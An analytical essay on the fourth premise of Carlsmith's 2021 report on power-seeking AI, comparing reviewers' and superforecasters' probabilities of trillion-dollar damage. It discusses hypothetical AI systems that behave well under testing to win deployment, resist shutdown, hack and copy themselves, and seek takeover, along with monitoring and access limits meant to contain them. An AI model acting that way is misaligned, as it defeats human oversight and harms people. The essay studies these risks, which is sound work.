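# How likely misaligned AI is to seek power at large scale: the reviewers' disagreement over the fourth premise of Carlsmith's 2021 report

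## What the fourth premise says and why its author gave it 65%

Some researchers fear that people will build very capable AI systems with the wrong objectives, that these systems will gain power nobody meant them to have, and that humanity will never be able to take it back. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for versions of this for years, usually without saying how likely they thought each step was. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability. The fourth premise is that, by 2070, some AI systems will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave it 65%, assuming the first three premises are true. Later reviewers of the report gave the fourth premise anything from 10% to 95%.

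Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on risks from AI, and wrote the report for its "Worldview Investigations" project. When he announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described its views as "rough, unstable" and as his own rather than the organisation's. He wanted to lay out an argument that he and others already took seriously so that readers who disagree can point to the step they reject. He chose 2070 as the cut-off because he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

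### The systems and the behaviour in question

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could predict, at least as well as a person could, how people would react if it resisted a shutdown, and it would use the same model when planning. AlphaGo isn't an APS system because, although it plans, it models only the board game Go.

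A system can meet the capability bar while being narrow, and Carlsmith says he deliberately erred towards counting weaker systems, including some that might not be very threatening even in aggregate. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the fourth harder, since a system can count as APS and still be unable to do a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith uses "misaligned behaviour" to mean unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but its objectives may be fine. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Misaligned power-seeking is a narrower category. A system that runs an electrical grid might, because of a flaw in its objectives, send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms.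 That is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system hasn't tried to gain anything or to hold on to what it has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted an engineer's attempt to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects flawed objectives to lead to this kind of behaviour by default, because power helps with almost any objective. This thesis is called instrumental convergence, and several reviewers dispute it.

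He also distinguishes two standards of safety. A system is fully PS-aligned ("PS" stands for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input that the laws of physics allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it will actually receive. The premises use only the practical standard, which depends on a system's surroundings as much as on the system itself. A model that is practically PS-aligned while it does a narrow job on a computer with no internet connection might no longer be so once somebody gives it access to a bank account.

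### The six premises

The table lists the premises in order, with the short labels Carlsmith used in later discussion. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it. The last column gives the chance, on Carlsmith's numbers, that every premise down to that row is true, calculated by multiplying the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given those above | All premises so far |
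|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty: practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
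| 5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six premises' probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that the exact wording of the premises doesn't cover. He also reported that low-end and high-end values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the overall figure, and he left the six numbers in the text unchanged, so readers can't tell from the report how much of the increase comes from the fourth premise.

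The 65% assumes that the first three premises are true, meaning that APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, and safe ones are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that at least one of these premises is false, so his probability that AI will cause a trillion-dollar disaster by the route the premises describe is much lower, about 14% (the last column).

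Carlsmith's fifth premise gives a 40% chance that damage on this scale goes on to become complete disempowerment, and 40% of 65% is 26%. If the first three premises hold, he therefore sees a 26% chance that humans lose control for good, a 39% chance of at least a trillion dollars of damage that stops short of that, and a 35% chance that the damage never reaches a trillion. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he remarked that basically any catastrophe of the kind he has in mind would make the fourth, fifth and sixth premises true. Misaligned systems that took over the world would have done at least a trillion dollars of damage along the way, so anyone who thinks a takeover likely, given the first three premises, has to give the fourth at least as high a probability. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could still give the fourth premise either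 a high or a low probability.

### What has to happen for the fourth premise to be true

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some APS systems, once deployed, will encounter inputs "where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways". As a rough threshold for "high-impact", he suggests that the systems collectively cause more than $1 trillion in damage (in 2021 dollars). The premise combines several separate conditions.

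The third premise concerns only how hard safe systems are to build relative to unsafe ones. The argument also requires that unsafe systems be deployed. If safe systems are hard to build, people could in principle choose not to deploy the unsafe ones. Carlsmith gives the example of aircraft. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would usually not fly, rather than keep crashing. He defines deployment as the move from the laboratory or test environment into a position of real-world influence, including influence through humans who follow a system's instructions. This move can be gradual, and it can also happen without anyone deciding on it, when a system escapes its training environment.

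The systems also have to meet inputs on which they seek power. A practically PS-misaligned system is defined as one that seeks power on some input it actually meets, so deploying one guarantees at least a little misaligned power-seeking. If a system's operators keep it away from every input that would trigger power-seeking, it counts as practically PS-aligned. The uncertainty in the fourth premise is therefore mostly about whether people deploy practically PS-misaligned systems and how much harm the power-seeking does.

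Misaligned power-seeking might do very little damage. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In another, a robot policeman pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes orders. At the other extreme is a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them, which might be very difficult to eradicate. Of these, only something like the last looks capable of causing a trillion dollars of damage.

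No single system has to cause all the damage, though, because the premise counts the total. Carlsmith stresses elsewhere in the report that many uncoordinated systems can together produce a catastrophe even if no one deployment is the cause. The premise also sets no time limit on the damage other than the year 2070, so fifty billion dollars a year for twenty years would be enough. But the damage has to come from misaligned power-seeking. Losses from a war that people fight with AI weapons under their own control wouldn't count, and neither would the blackout in the town that the grid system neglected.

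Finally, the 2070 deadline affects the fourth premise, though Carlsmith doesn't spell out how. He notes that his numbers are "for 2070 in particular" and that later dates would push them up. The first premise is true whether APS systems become feasible in 2035 or 2068, but if it's 2068, people would have only two years to build the systems, deploy them widely, and suffer a trillion dollars of damage. A person could be almost certain that misaligned APS systems would do that much harm eventually and still hesitate to say it would happen by 2070.

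The size of this effect depends on when one expects APS systems. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts a fifth of the arrivals so close to 2070 that the chance of a trillion dollars of damage before the deadline is only 20%. To reach 65% overall, the forecaster would need to put the chance at about 76% for the earlier arrivals. If only a tenth of the arrivals were that late, the figure for the rest would be 70%. Carlsmith mentions that, as of April 2021, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence. Anyone who shared that view could mostly ignore the deadline, which was three decades later. His own estimate of 65% for feasibility by 2070 is more cautious and leaves more room for late arrivals. He doesn't say how much he lowered his estimate for the fourth premise to account for them.

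### How much damage a trillion dollars is

World output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion, so the threshold is about 1% of that year's output. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will be about four times as large in 2070, and the same sum, in 2021 dollars, will be about a quarter of 1% of output.

Carlsmith gives the costs of several disasters for scale, all in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, roughly a sixth of the fourth premise's trillion-dollar threshold, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident cost about $770 billion. He takes both figures from a list on Wikipedia. For Covid-19 in the United States alone, he cites an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers of about $16 trillion, sixteen times the threshold. An ordinary product failure costs far less than a trillion dollars. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which Carlsmith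 uses elsewhere as an example of what carelessness can cost a company, led to about $20 billion in direct costs, a fiftieth of the threshold, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Humanity has gone through at least one trillion-dollar disaster in recent memory and kept control of its affairs, so damage on that scale falls well short of the end of the world. Still, no company has an interest in causing such a loss, and governments would take it seriously. Some reviewers doubt that the trillion-dollar threshold marks a real stage on the way to disempowerment.

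### Why Carlsmith said 65%

Carlsmith's case for a probability above one half assumes that the earlier premises are true. If there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and misaligned ones that still look attractive are much easier to build than aligned ones, then people are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed, and some people will be tempted to deploy them. Carlsmith thinks the probability of large failures "goes up a lot" at that point. He explicitly defends the number in only a few sentences, but they draw on a whole chapter about why anyone would deploy such a system.

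Carlsmith begins that chapter by conceding that obvious misalignment is mostly a commercial problem, which developers will either fix or avoid by dropping the product. A cleaning robot that kills the family cat will not sell, and a developer who sees a system misbehave in testing has good reason not to release it. He worries more about systems that prove useful and behave well in testing. The developer then has to judge how they will behave on inputs that no test covered, in a world that is changing fast, partly because of them. A system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well while people are watching, because deployment would give it more, so good test results are weaker evidence about its objectives than one would like. The problem can also arise without deception, since a system may be sincere in the laboratory and meet its first real opportunity for power a year after release.

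He uses a thought experiment to illustrate how tempting useful systems are. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food, but they can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. Carlsmith guesses that they wouldn't stay confined. There would be a pandemic, or a rival would start to use the chimpanzees, and their contact with the outside world would grow until some of them had a chance to take power. The example assumes a lot, including that the chimpanzees are superhuman from the start and that everyone knows it, so it illustrates the temptation better than it shows how people would respond.

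Two things make caution harder to maintain. First, whoever deploys a system gets the profit or military advantage, while everyone shares the risk, much as with carbon emissions. Each deployment may add only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. If a hundred deployments each carried an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Carlsmith gives no such calculation, and real failures wouldn't be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. That would make it more likely that no failures occurred, but any that did occur would be more widespread. Second, as the technology spreads, more companies and governments become able to build APS systems, and some will be less careful than others. Care takes time and money, so the less careful may pull ahead, and the rest then face pressure to lower their standards or drop out. Carlsmith allows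 that the most responsible developers may also be the best funded and the most talented, and that pharmaceutical firms compete hard to be first without a collapse in safety standards. Still, he calls himself pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as an example.

He still leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false, for three reasons. First, he expects a good number of warning shots, visible but limited failures, before anything on this scale, so the premise can only come true if people respond to them inadequately. Second, the misaligned systems may be limited in what they can do or how far ahead they plan. A system whose objectives concern only the next few hours has little use for a scheme that takes years, and one that is brilliant at chemistry but can't hack or persuade will find it hard to do a trillion dollars of damage. Third, failures this costly would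 be enormous mistakes from the point of view of the people making them, who have market, regulatory and self-preservation incentives to avoid them.

Operators can act on those incentives by withholding tools and access, and by watching a system closely enough that it gains nothing from misbehaving. An employer treats a self-interested contractor in roughly the same way, paying him for the work but keeping him away from the company account. Carlsmith expects such measures to help, but he worries that they depend on the system not being too clever, and that customers will keep asking for systems that are more capable and pursue longer-term goals.

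Carlsmith offers 65% as a subjective best guess that readers should hold lightly, and he doesn't divide the remaining 35% among his three reasons. He also doesn't discuss the fact that several of the considerations against the fourth premise had already lowered his estimate for the third, Alignment Difficulty. He gave that premise only 40%, partly because he expected testing to expose many problems, and because fear of regulation, liability and public backlash would make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. If the third premise is true, some of those safeguards have already proved weaker than hoped, since misaligned systems look attractive to deploy despite them. A forecaster who counts the same safeguards again at full strength will give the fourth premise too low a probability. Carlsmith's remark that the probability goes up a lot once the earlier premises are in place suggests he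 saw this, but his few sentences of explanation don't show how far he allowed for it.

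## The estimates of twelve reviewers and a superforecaster panel

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve of them let it publish their answers, two anonymously, and Carlsmith put the reviews online with his replies between the reviewers' paragraphs. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

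The reviews come from different times. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) is dated 10 August 2021. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review to the collection in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy told the reviewers to read the report before filling in a form of twenty questions, so they had all seen Carlsmith's 65% before giving their own figures. It also told them that short answers were fine and that their probabilities need only convey "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim in question".

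A footnote gives one way to understand such a probability. Somebody who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than win it if the event happens. By the same test, a reviewer who gives the fourth premise 65% would be equally happy with a bet that pays $10,000 if the premise comes true or a ticket with a 65% chance of winning $10,000. Since the fourth premise is conditional on the first three, the bet is off if any of those is false.

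The question about the fourth premise was number 12, under the heading "Correction". Just above it was a summary of Carlsmith's views on whether people could stop misaligned systems from disempowering everybody. His reasons for expecting people to deploy misaligned systems came one section earlier, above the question about the third premise, Alignment Difficulty. This order is odd because whether people deploy such systems is a large part of the fourth premise, while the chance of stopping a takeover bears more directly on the fifth. A reviewer who went straight through the form would have had correction freshly in mind when answering question 12, and might already have counted the pressure to deploy towards the third premise. At least one reviewer, Aschenbrenner, applied his views on correction only to the fifth premise, lowering his answer there because he thinks correction will be much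 easier than Carlsmith does.

### The answers

Eleven reviewers gave a figure for the fourth premise as Carlsmith words it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the twelfth, Nate Soares, mostly discussed a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix, with three premises and no separate step for a trillion dollars of damage. Near the end he also estimated all six premises, "choosing numbers off the cuff to 5% precision", and gave the fourth 95%. He did this to check a worry about arguments with many steps, and he expected his conditional probabilities to rise if he thought about them longer. Because his 95% is a quick guess, the averages below appear both with and without it.

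Ben Garfinkel gave 50% in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The table lists everyone's answer to the fourth premise, from highest to lowest. The next column gives the product of each reviewer's answers to the first four premises, and the last gives their overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

| Reviewer | Background | Fourth premise, given the first three | First four premises all true | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
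|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk | 95% (off the cuff) | 73% | over 77% |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 95% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecaster, later an author of the *AI 2027* scenario | 90% | 47% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster, later an author of *AI 2027* | 90% | 39% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher | 80% | 25% | 12% |
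| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | over 80% | no figure for the third premise | under 0.001% |
| Aschenbrenner | Trained in economics | 65% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 63% | 14% | 9% |
| Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 50% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher | 40% | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 30% | 0.005% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 10% | 3.6% | 2% |
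| Carlsmith | Author of the report | 65% | 14% | 5% |

The reviewers could give an overall figure that didn't follow from their other answers. Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% is higher than his probability for the first four premises alone, because he suspects that multiplying the premises' probabilities gives too low a result.

If Anonymous 2's "over 80%" counts as 80%, the eleven reviewers who answered the question as worded have a median estimate of 65% and a mean of 63%. A higher figure for Anonymous 2 would not change the median and could raise the mean to at most 65%. With Soares included, the median is 72.5% and the mean is about 66%.

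These averages are close to Carlsmith's own 65%, but only two reviewers, Aschenbrenner and Nanda, gave estimates within ten points of it. Five of the eleven estimates are 80% or higher, and four are 50% or lower. They range from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1), a 171-fold difference in odds.

With so few people, the median also depends heavily on whom Open Philanthropy happened to ask. Two more reviewers who shared Lifland's view would have moved it from 65% to 80%, whereas two more who shared Thorstad's would have moved it only to 63%. Nor were the reviewers a random sample of experts. Four of the twelve are philosophers, and several hold strong views on AI risk. Soares went on to write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong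 enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI will disempower humanity. Nanda is now closer to the practical work, and co-authored *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) at Google DeepMind. I wouldn't read an average of these people's estimates as the opinion of a field.

### Anchoring

People tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Aschenbrenner wrote, "I'll accept Joe's 65% probability here", and he describes himself as less steeped in the AI debate, so he had some reason to rely on Carlsmith's figure. He is also the median reviewer, with five people above him and five below, so the exact match between the group's median and Carlsmith's number depends on his answer. Without him, the median rises to 71.5%, although the mean stays at 63%.

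Nobody else answered 65%, and the answers ranged from 10% to 95%, so the reviewers don't seem to have been afraid to depart from Carlsmith's figure. There is more reason to suspect his influence on the second premise, Incentives, where four reviewers gave exactly his 80%, though they may simply have agreed with him or liked round numbers. All the reviewers had seen his estimates, so there is no comparison group to show how much those estimates affected their answers.

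Some of the reviewers had also discussed the argument with Carlsmith before. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and talked to him about them, and Soares mentions that he and his colleagues had criticised a draft. A reviewer who has argued with Carlsmith probably understands the premises better, but these discussions make the twelve answers less independent than they appear.

### Whether the reviewers answered the same question

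The reviewers' probabilities for the fourth premise are conditional on the earlier premises, which they interpreted differently. Garfinkel gave the third premise only 15%, on the assumption that the misalignment had to reach "some minimum level of seriousness". Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40%, but said that the vast majority of this was for systems that are only "subtly misaligned". Garfinkel's 50% for the fourth premise therefore applies to a smaller and more serious set of futures than Aschenbrenner's 65%. If Garfinkel had included the milder cases, he would probably have given the fourth premise less than 50%, and the gap between the two estimates would be wider than it is in the table.

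Thorstad's 30% is conditional on the third premise being true, and he gives that premise a one in a thousand chance. It's hard to settle on such an estimate, because he has to imagine a world in which he was badly wrong about AI, and his answer depends on which mistake he imagines. Anonymous 2 gives no figure for the third premise, so it's unclear what that reviewer was assuming in answering "over 80%".

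The trillion-dollar damage threshold was also unclear. Garfinkel was "very unsure" what to picture, since a financial crash, a pandemic and a policy that slows economic growth could all do that much damage. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that there was some ambiguity. With questions this ambiguous, a ten-point gap between two reviewers may not reflect a real disagreement, but the gap between Anonymous 1 and Wallace is probably too large for ambiguity alone to explain.

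### The fourth premise and the overall estimate

A reviewer's answer to the fourth premise is a poor guide to how worried they are about AI. Wallace gave the highest answer of the eleven and Anonymous 1 the lowest, but both put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2%. Wallace thinks it only 10% likely that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, so most of his doubt comes before the fourth premise. Anonymous 1 thinks APS systems 90% likely and gives Alignment Difficulty 80%, but expects people to learn from early failures in time to prevent very costly ones. Multiplying the probabilities of all four premises gives a higher chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster for Anonymous 1 (3.6%) than for Wallace (2.3%).

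Reviewers who give similar answers on the fourth premise can also reach very different overall probabilities of catastrophe. Levinstein answered 80% and Anonymous 2 over 80%, but Levinstein's overall probability is 12% and Anonymous 2's is below 0.001%. Anonymous 2's is so low because that reviewer gives far less than 1% to the fifth premise and far less than 0.1% to the sixth, Catastrophe, which the reviewer may have misread.

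One can check this across the group by ranking the eleven reviewers on each answer and comparing the orders. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the orders are the same, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation between the fourth premise and the overall probability is 0.47. If the orders were random, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur about one time in seven. Some positive correlation is likely anyway, since the fourth premise is one of the steps that lead to the overall probability. For the fifth premise, Disempowerment, the correlation is 0.79, so a reviewer's answer on that premise is a better guide to their overall probability than their answer on the fourth.

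### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a second set of reviews from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with unusually accurate track records. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy reports that its contract with Good Judgment was worth $231,000.

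Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report. They filled in nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, with one extra question about whether splitting the argument into premises had lowered their estimates. They first worked alone, and then Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts there. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for final changes and took the median of everyone's most recent forecasts. The median for the fourth premise was 25%.

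Among the earlier reviewers, only Anonymous 1 gave a lower estimate than the panel's 25%, and Thorstad's 30% is the next lowest. In odds, the panel's figure is 1 to 3, while Carlsmith's is nearly 2 to 1 in favour, a difference of more than a factor of five. The superforecasters had also seen Carlsmith's predictions. If his 65% anchored them, it presumably raised their estimate.

The discussion gave the panel a chance to catch misreadings that a lone reviewer would miss. But it also means that the twenty-one opinions behind the 25% median weren't independent, since a few persuasive members could have moved many of the others. The spreadsheet of individual forecasts, which predates the discussion, labels some forecasters AI experts and others non-experts, and the final median pools both groups. The spreadsheet also shows how much the definitions matter. One AI expert submitted two sets of forecasts,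 for two readings of "strategic awareness", and they differed enough to distort the group's median until Carlsmith averaged them.

Good Judgment's forecasters earned their reputation on questions that are usually resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for 2070, and the fourth premise is harder to forecast because it assumes the first three are true. The forecasters' skill at weighing evidence may well carry over, but there's little data on how far.

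The panel also seems less dismissive of the risk when its 25% is read alongside its other answers. It gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying these medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Perhaps the superforecasters were readier to call alignment difficult and so counted milder cases as meeting the first three premises, as Aschenbrenner did. That would lower the probability of great damage given those premises, but not the overall risk. Multiplying medians is only a rough way to combine a group's views, but including the fourth premise gives a probability of about 10% for a trillion-dollar disaster by this route, compared with Carlsmith's 14%.

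## The case for 80% or more

Six of the twelve reviewers gave the fourth premise a probability of 80% or higher: Soares, Wallace, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Levinstein and Anonymous 2. They agree on little else, and Wallace and Anonymous 2 are among the less worried half of the twelve.

Several of them also explained their number only indirectly. Under the instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner's copy of the form, reviewers did not need to repeat content already discussed, so anyone who found Carlsmith's reasons convincing could give a higher figure without explaining it. Carlsmith's summaries of the main objections contain no direct reason for the figures that Wallace, Levinstein and Anonymous 2 gave, so readers have to infer their reasoning from their other answers.

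The second-to-last column of the table gives the chance that alignment is hard and a trillion dollars of damage follows, given that APS systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. The last column gives the chance that the damage occurs and escalates to complete disempowerment, given the first three premises.

| Reviewer | Third premise | Fourth premise | Third and fourth, given the first two | Fourth and fifth, given the first three |
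|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 90% | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 29% | 71% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 68% | 86% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 68% | 72% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 52% | 40% |
| Anonymous 2 | no figure | over 80% | no figure | under 1% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 26% | 26% |

Soares and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at 86% or more if the first three premises hold. Any takeover makes the fourth premise true, so they could hardly have given it a much lower probability than they did. Levinstein thinks humanity is as likely as not to recover from damage on this scale, and Anonymous 2 is almost sure it would, so these two reviewers' high answers must come from expecting expensive failures that people survive without losing control.

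### How a sceptic of the third premise can be nearly certain of the fourth

Wallace gives the third premise, Alignment Difficulty, only 30%, less than Carlsmith does. According to Carlsmith's summary of his review, Wallace suspects that learning to build APS systems will be closely connected with learning how their goals and motivations work. He also doubts that developers will give such systems their goals by anything as crude as training data. On this view, engineers who understood enough to build an APS system would probably understand enough to give it the goals they wanted.

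If the third premise is true anyway, developers have built APS systems without understanding what the systems are trying to do, and the unsafe ones look good enough to release. Wallace was counting on that understanding to keep people safe. Similarly, someone might think a flight is very safe because the pilots are well trained, but expect a crash on learning that nobody on board can fly. A low probability for the third premise is therefore consistent with a high one for the fourth.

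Carlsmith's optimism depends less on such understanding. Some of his reasons, such as limits on the systems' abilities, could still hold if alignment proved hard, so he thinks it more likely than Wallace does that the damage would stay small.

Combining the two premises removes most of the difference between Wallace and Carlsmith. Given feasible APS systems and strong incentives, Wallace's answers imply a 29% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by this route, and Carlsmith's imply 26%. Wallace's combined figure is the median among the eleven reviewers who gave figures for both premises. His 95% therefore gives little support to anyone who thinks alignment is hard for reasons other than his.

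Wallace's 95% is also very high even if one accepts his reasoning. People who don't understand a system's goals can still watch what it does, restrict its access, sue its maker or switch it off. The remaining 5% has to cover every case in which such measures limit the damage. His answers are more worrying, though, for a reader who expects APS systems to grow out of today's language models. Developers shape those models largely with training data and feedback on their outputs, and understand only a little of what goes on inside them. If the same methods produce APS systems, Wallace's main reason for optimism about alignment no longer applies.

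### Deployment when the signs are bad

Carlsmith worries mostly about systems that behave well in testing. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that somebody may deploy a system even if it doesn't look all that good. He expects the period just before very capable AI to be chaotic, and gives examples. In one, a team finds that its system is drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans stop appearing. Outsiders warn that the retraining has removed only the signs that the tests detect, but the project continues. In another, the employees who recognise that a system is badly misaligned have too little standing to stop it. In a third, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the team decides that its own release is less dangerous than the government's use.

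The third example is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone on the team to be foolish. Suppose the team thinks its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 20% chance. Releasing the safer system looks sensible if that keeps the rival's off the market. But if the rival releases its system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 28%.

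For Soares's argument to hold, alignment only has to take longer than the time between when the first team gets a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. He doesn't assume that alignment is harder than any technical problem people have faced before. He compares hoping that it will be easy enough to hoping that one's code will have no bugs. He cites the 2016 elections and the world's response to the coronavirus as evidence of how institutions behave under pressure.

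Carlsmith replied that if the head of a leading laboratory saw a system's plan for killing everyone, the response would be a "substantially bigger freak-out" than deciding to retrain it. He was less sure about the response to subtler signs, and said much would depend on the kind of race the developers were in. He found the example of the reckless government "pretty imaginable".

He also expects a long delay between developing a system and using it at large scale. Armed forces won't hand their nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI they obtain, and both electricity and self-driving cars took a long time to spread. Carlsmith attributes the delay to regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology more than to any special concern about misaligned AI. Institutions that perform badly may even be too cautious, as he thinks they have been with nuclear power and cloning. He expects developers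 to deploy a system gradually, trying it in limited settings, learning what goes wrong, and taking back some of its access when they see a problem. This work would go on for years, with help from AI tools.

These replies answer Soares's most extreme example better than his general argument. The people in charge will be alarmed only if they see a blatant warning sign, and retraining can remove the sign while leaving the objective in place. Carlsmith himself writes in his report that a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that people detect. Alarm in one laboratory also doesn't stop another from going ahead. Slow adoption gives people time to learn, but if they don't use that time, the damage still comes later. A ten-year delay matters little for a system built in 2035, because the deadline is 2070. Software also spreads faster than electrical wiring, because customers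 don't have to rebuild anything to use it.

Soares's evidence is also thin. An election and a pandemic can show that institutions perform badly, but neither involved a company releasing a product that its own staff believed might kill them. A 95% estimate requires expecting failure in nearly every future, including those where the warning signs are clear and adoption is slow.

Soares also had more dangerous systems in mind. He says he is using his own concept of a worrying AI system in place of Carlsmith's. A system of his kind would need little more than an internet connection, since it could obtain money anonymously and hire people for physical work without meeting them. Carlsmith objected that stories of a complete takeover are harder to tell without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. This objection is weaker for the fourth premise, because causing a trillion dollars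 of damage takes much less than a takeover. Still, Carlsmith's definition also includes narrow systems that could do little harm, and a reviewer who leaves those out will give the premise a higher probability.

### Many actors, any one of whom can deploy

Lifland has a more general argument for high probabilities. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely some particular system, or set of systems, is to do great harm, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor deploys such a system. If many companies and governments can build APS systems, the fourth premise can come true even if most of them behave well. Lifland suggests that in a fairly safe state, the major developers might agree to slow down, and trustworthy AI systems below the APS level might help police everyone else. Since this is hard to achieve, he thinks very high probabilities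 may be justified even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed in reply that the question is important and that his report could perhaps have stressed it more.

If there are *n* deployments, each with an independent probability *p* of causing a trillion-dollar failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With fifty deployments and a 3% chance each, the chance of no failures is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one is about 78%.

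The result depends heavily on the number of deployments. At a 3% chance each, 35 deployments are enough to reach Carlsmith's 65%, 53 to reach 80% and 99 to reach 95%. A less than threefold difference in the expected number of risky deployments would therefore account for the whole gap between Carlsmith and the two highest reviewers. Four deployments are enough to pass the 10% of Anonymous 1, who thinks that far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit carbon. Nobody has measured the 3%, and a trillion dollars is a lot of damage for a single deployment to do.

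The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that deployments fail independently, which is false if developers share their methods. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the standard method has a serious flaw, which would give each deployment a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Otherwise the method is sound and no deployment fails. Each deployment still has a 3% chance of failing, as before, but the chance that at least one of the fifty fails is now only about 30%, because failures occur only if the method is flawed.

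The objection that failures are correlated between systems is weaker than it looks, because the fourth premise assumes the third. If safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, the standard method probably has a serious flaw. If knowing this raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 80%, the chance of at least one failure returns to about 80%. Correlation therefore lowers the estimate most for people who haven't yet taken the third premise into account.

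Shared safeguards are a better reason for doubt, because they could work even if alignment is hard. If regulators and computing providers together caught nine out of ten failures before they became large, each deployment's risk would fall to 0.3%, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure among the fifty would fall from 78% to 14%. With even odds that anyone sets up such a system, the overall figure is 46%, below every estimate in the high group. The fifty-deployment calculation also leaves out what people might learn from earlier, smaller failures.

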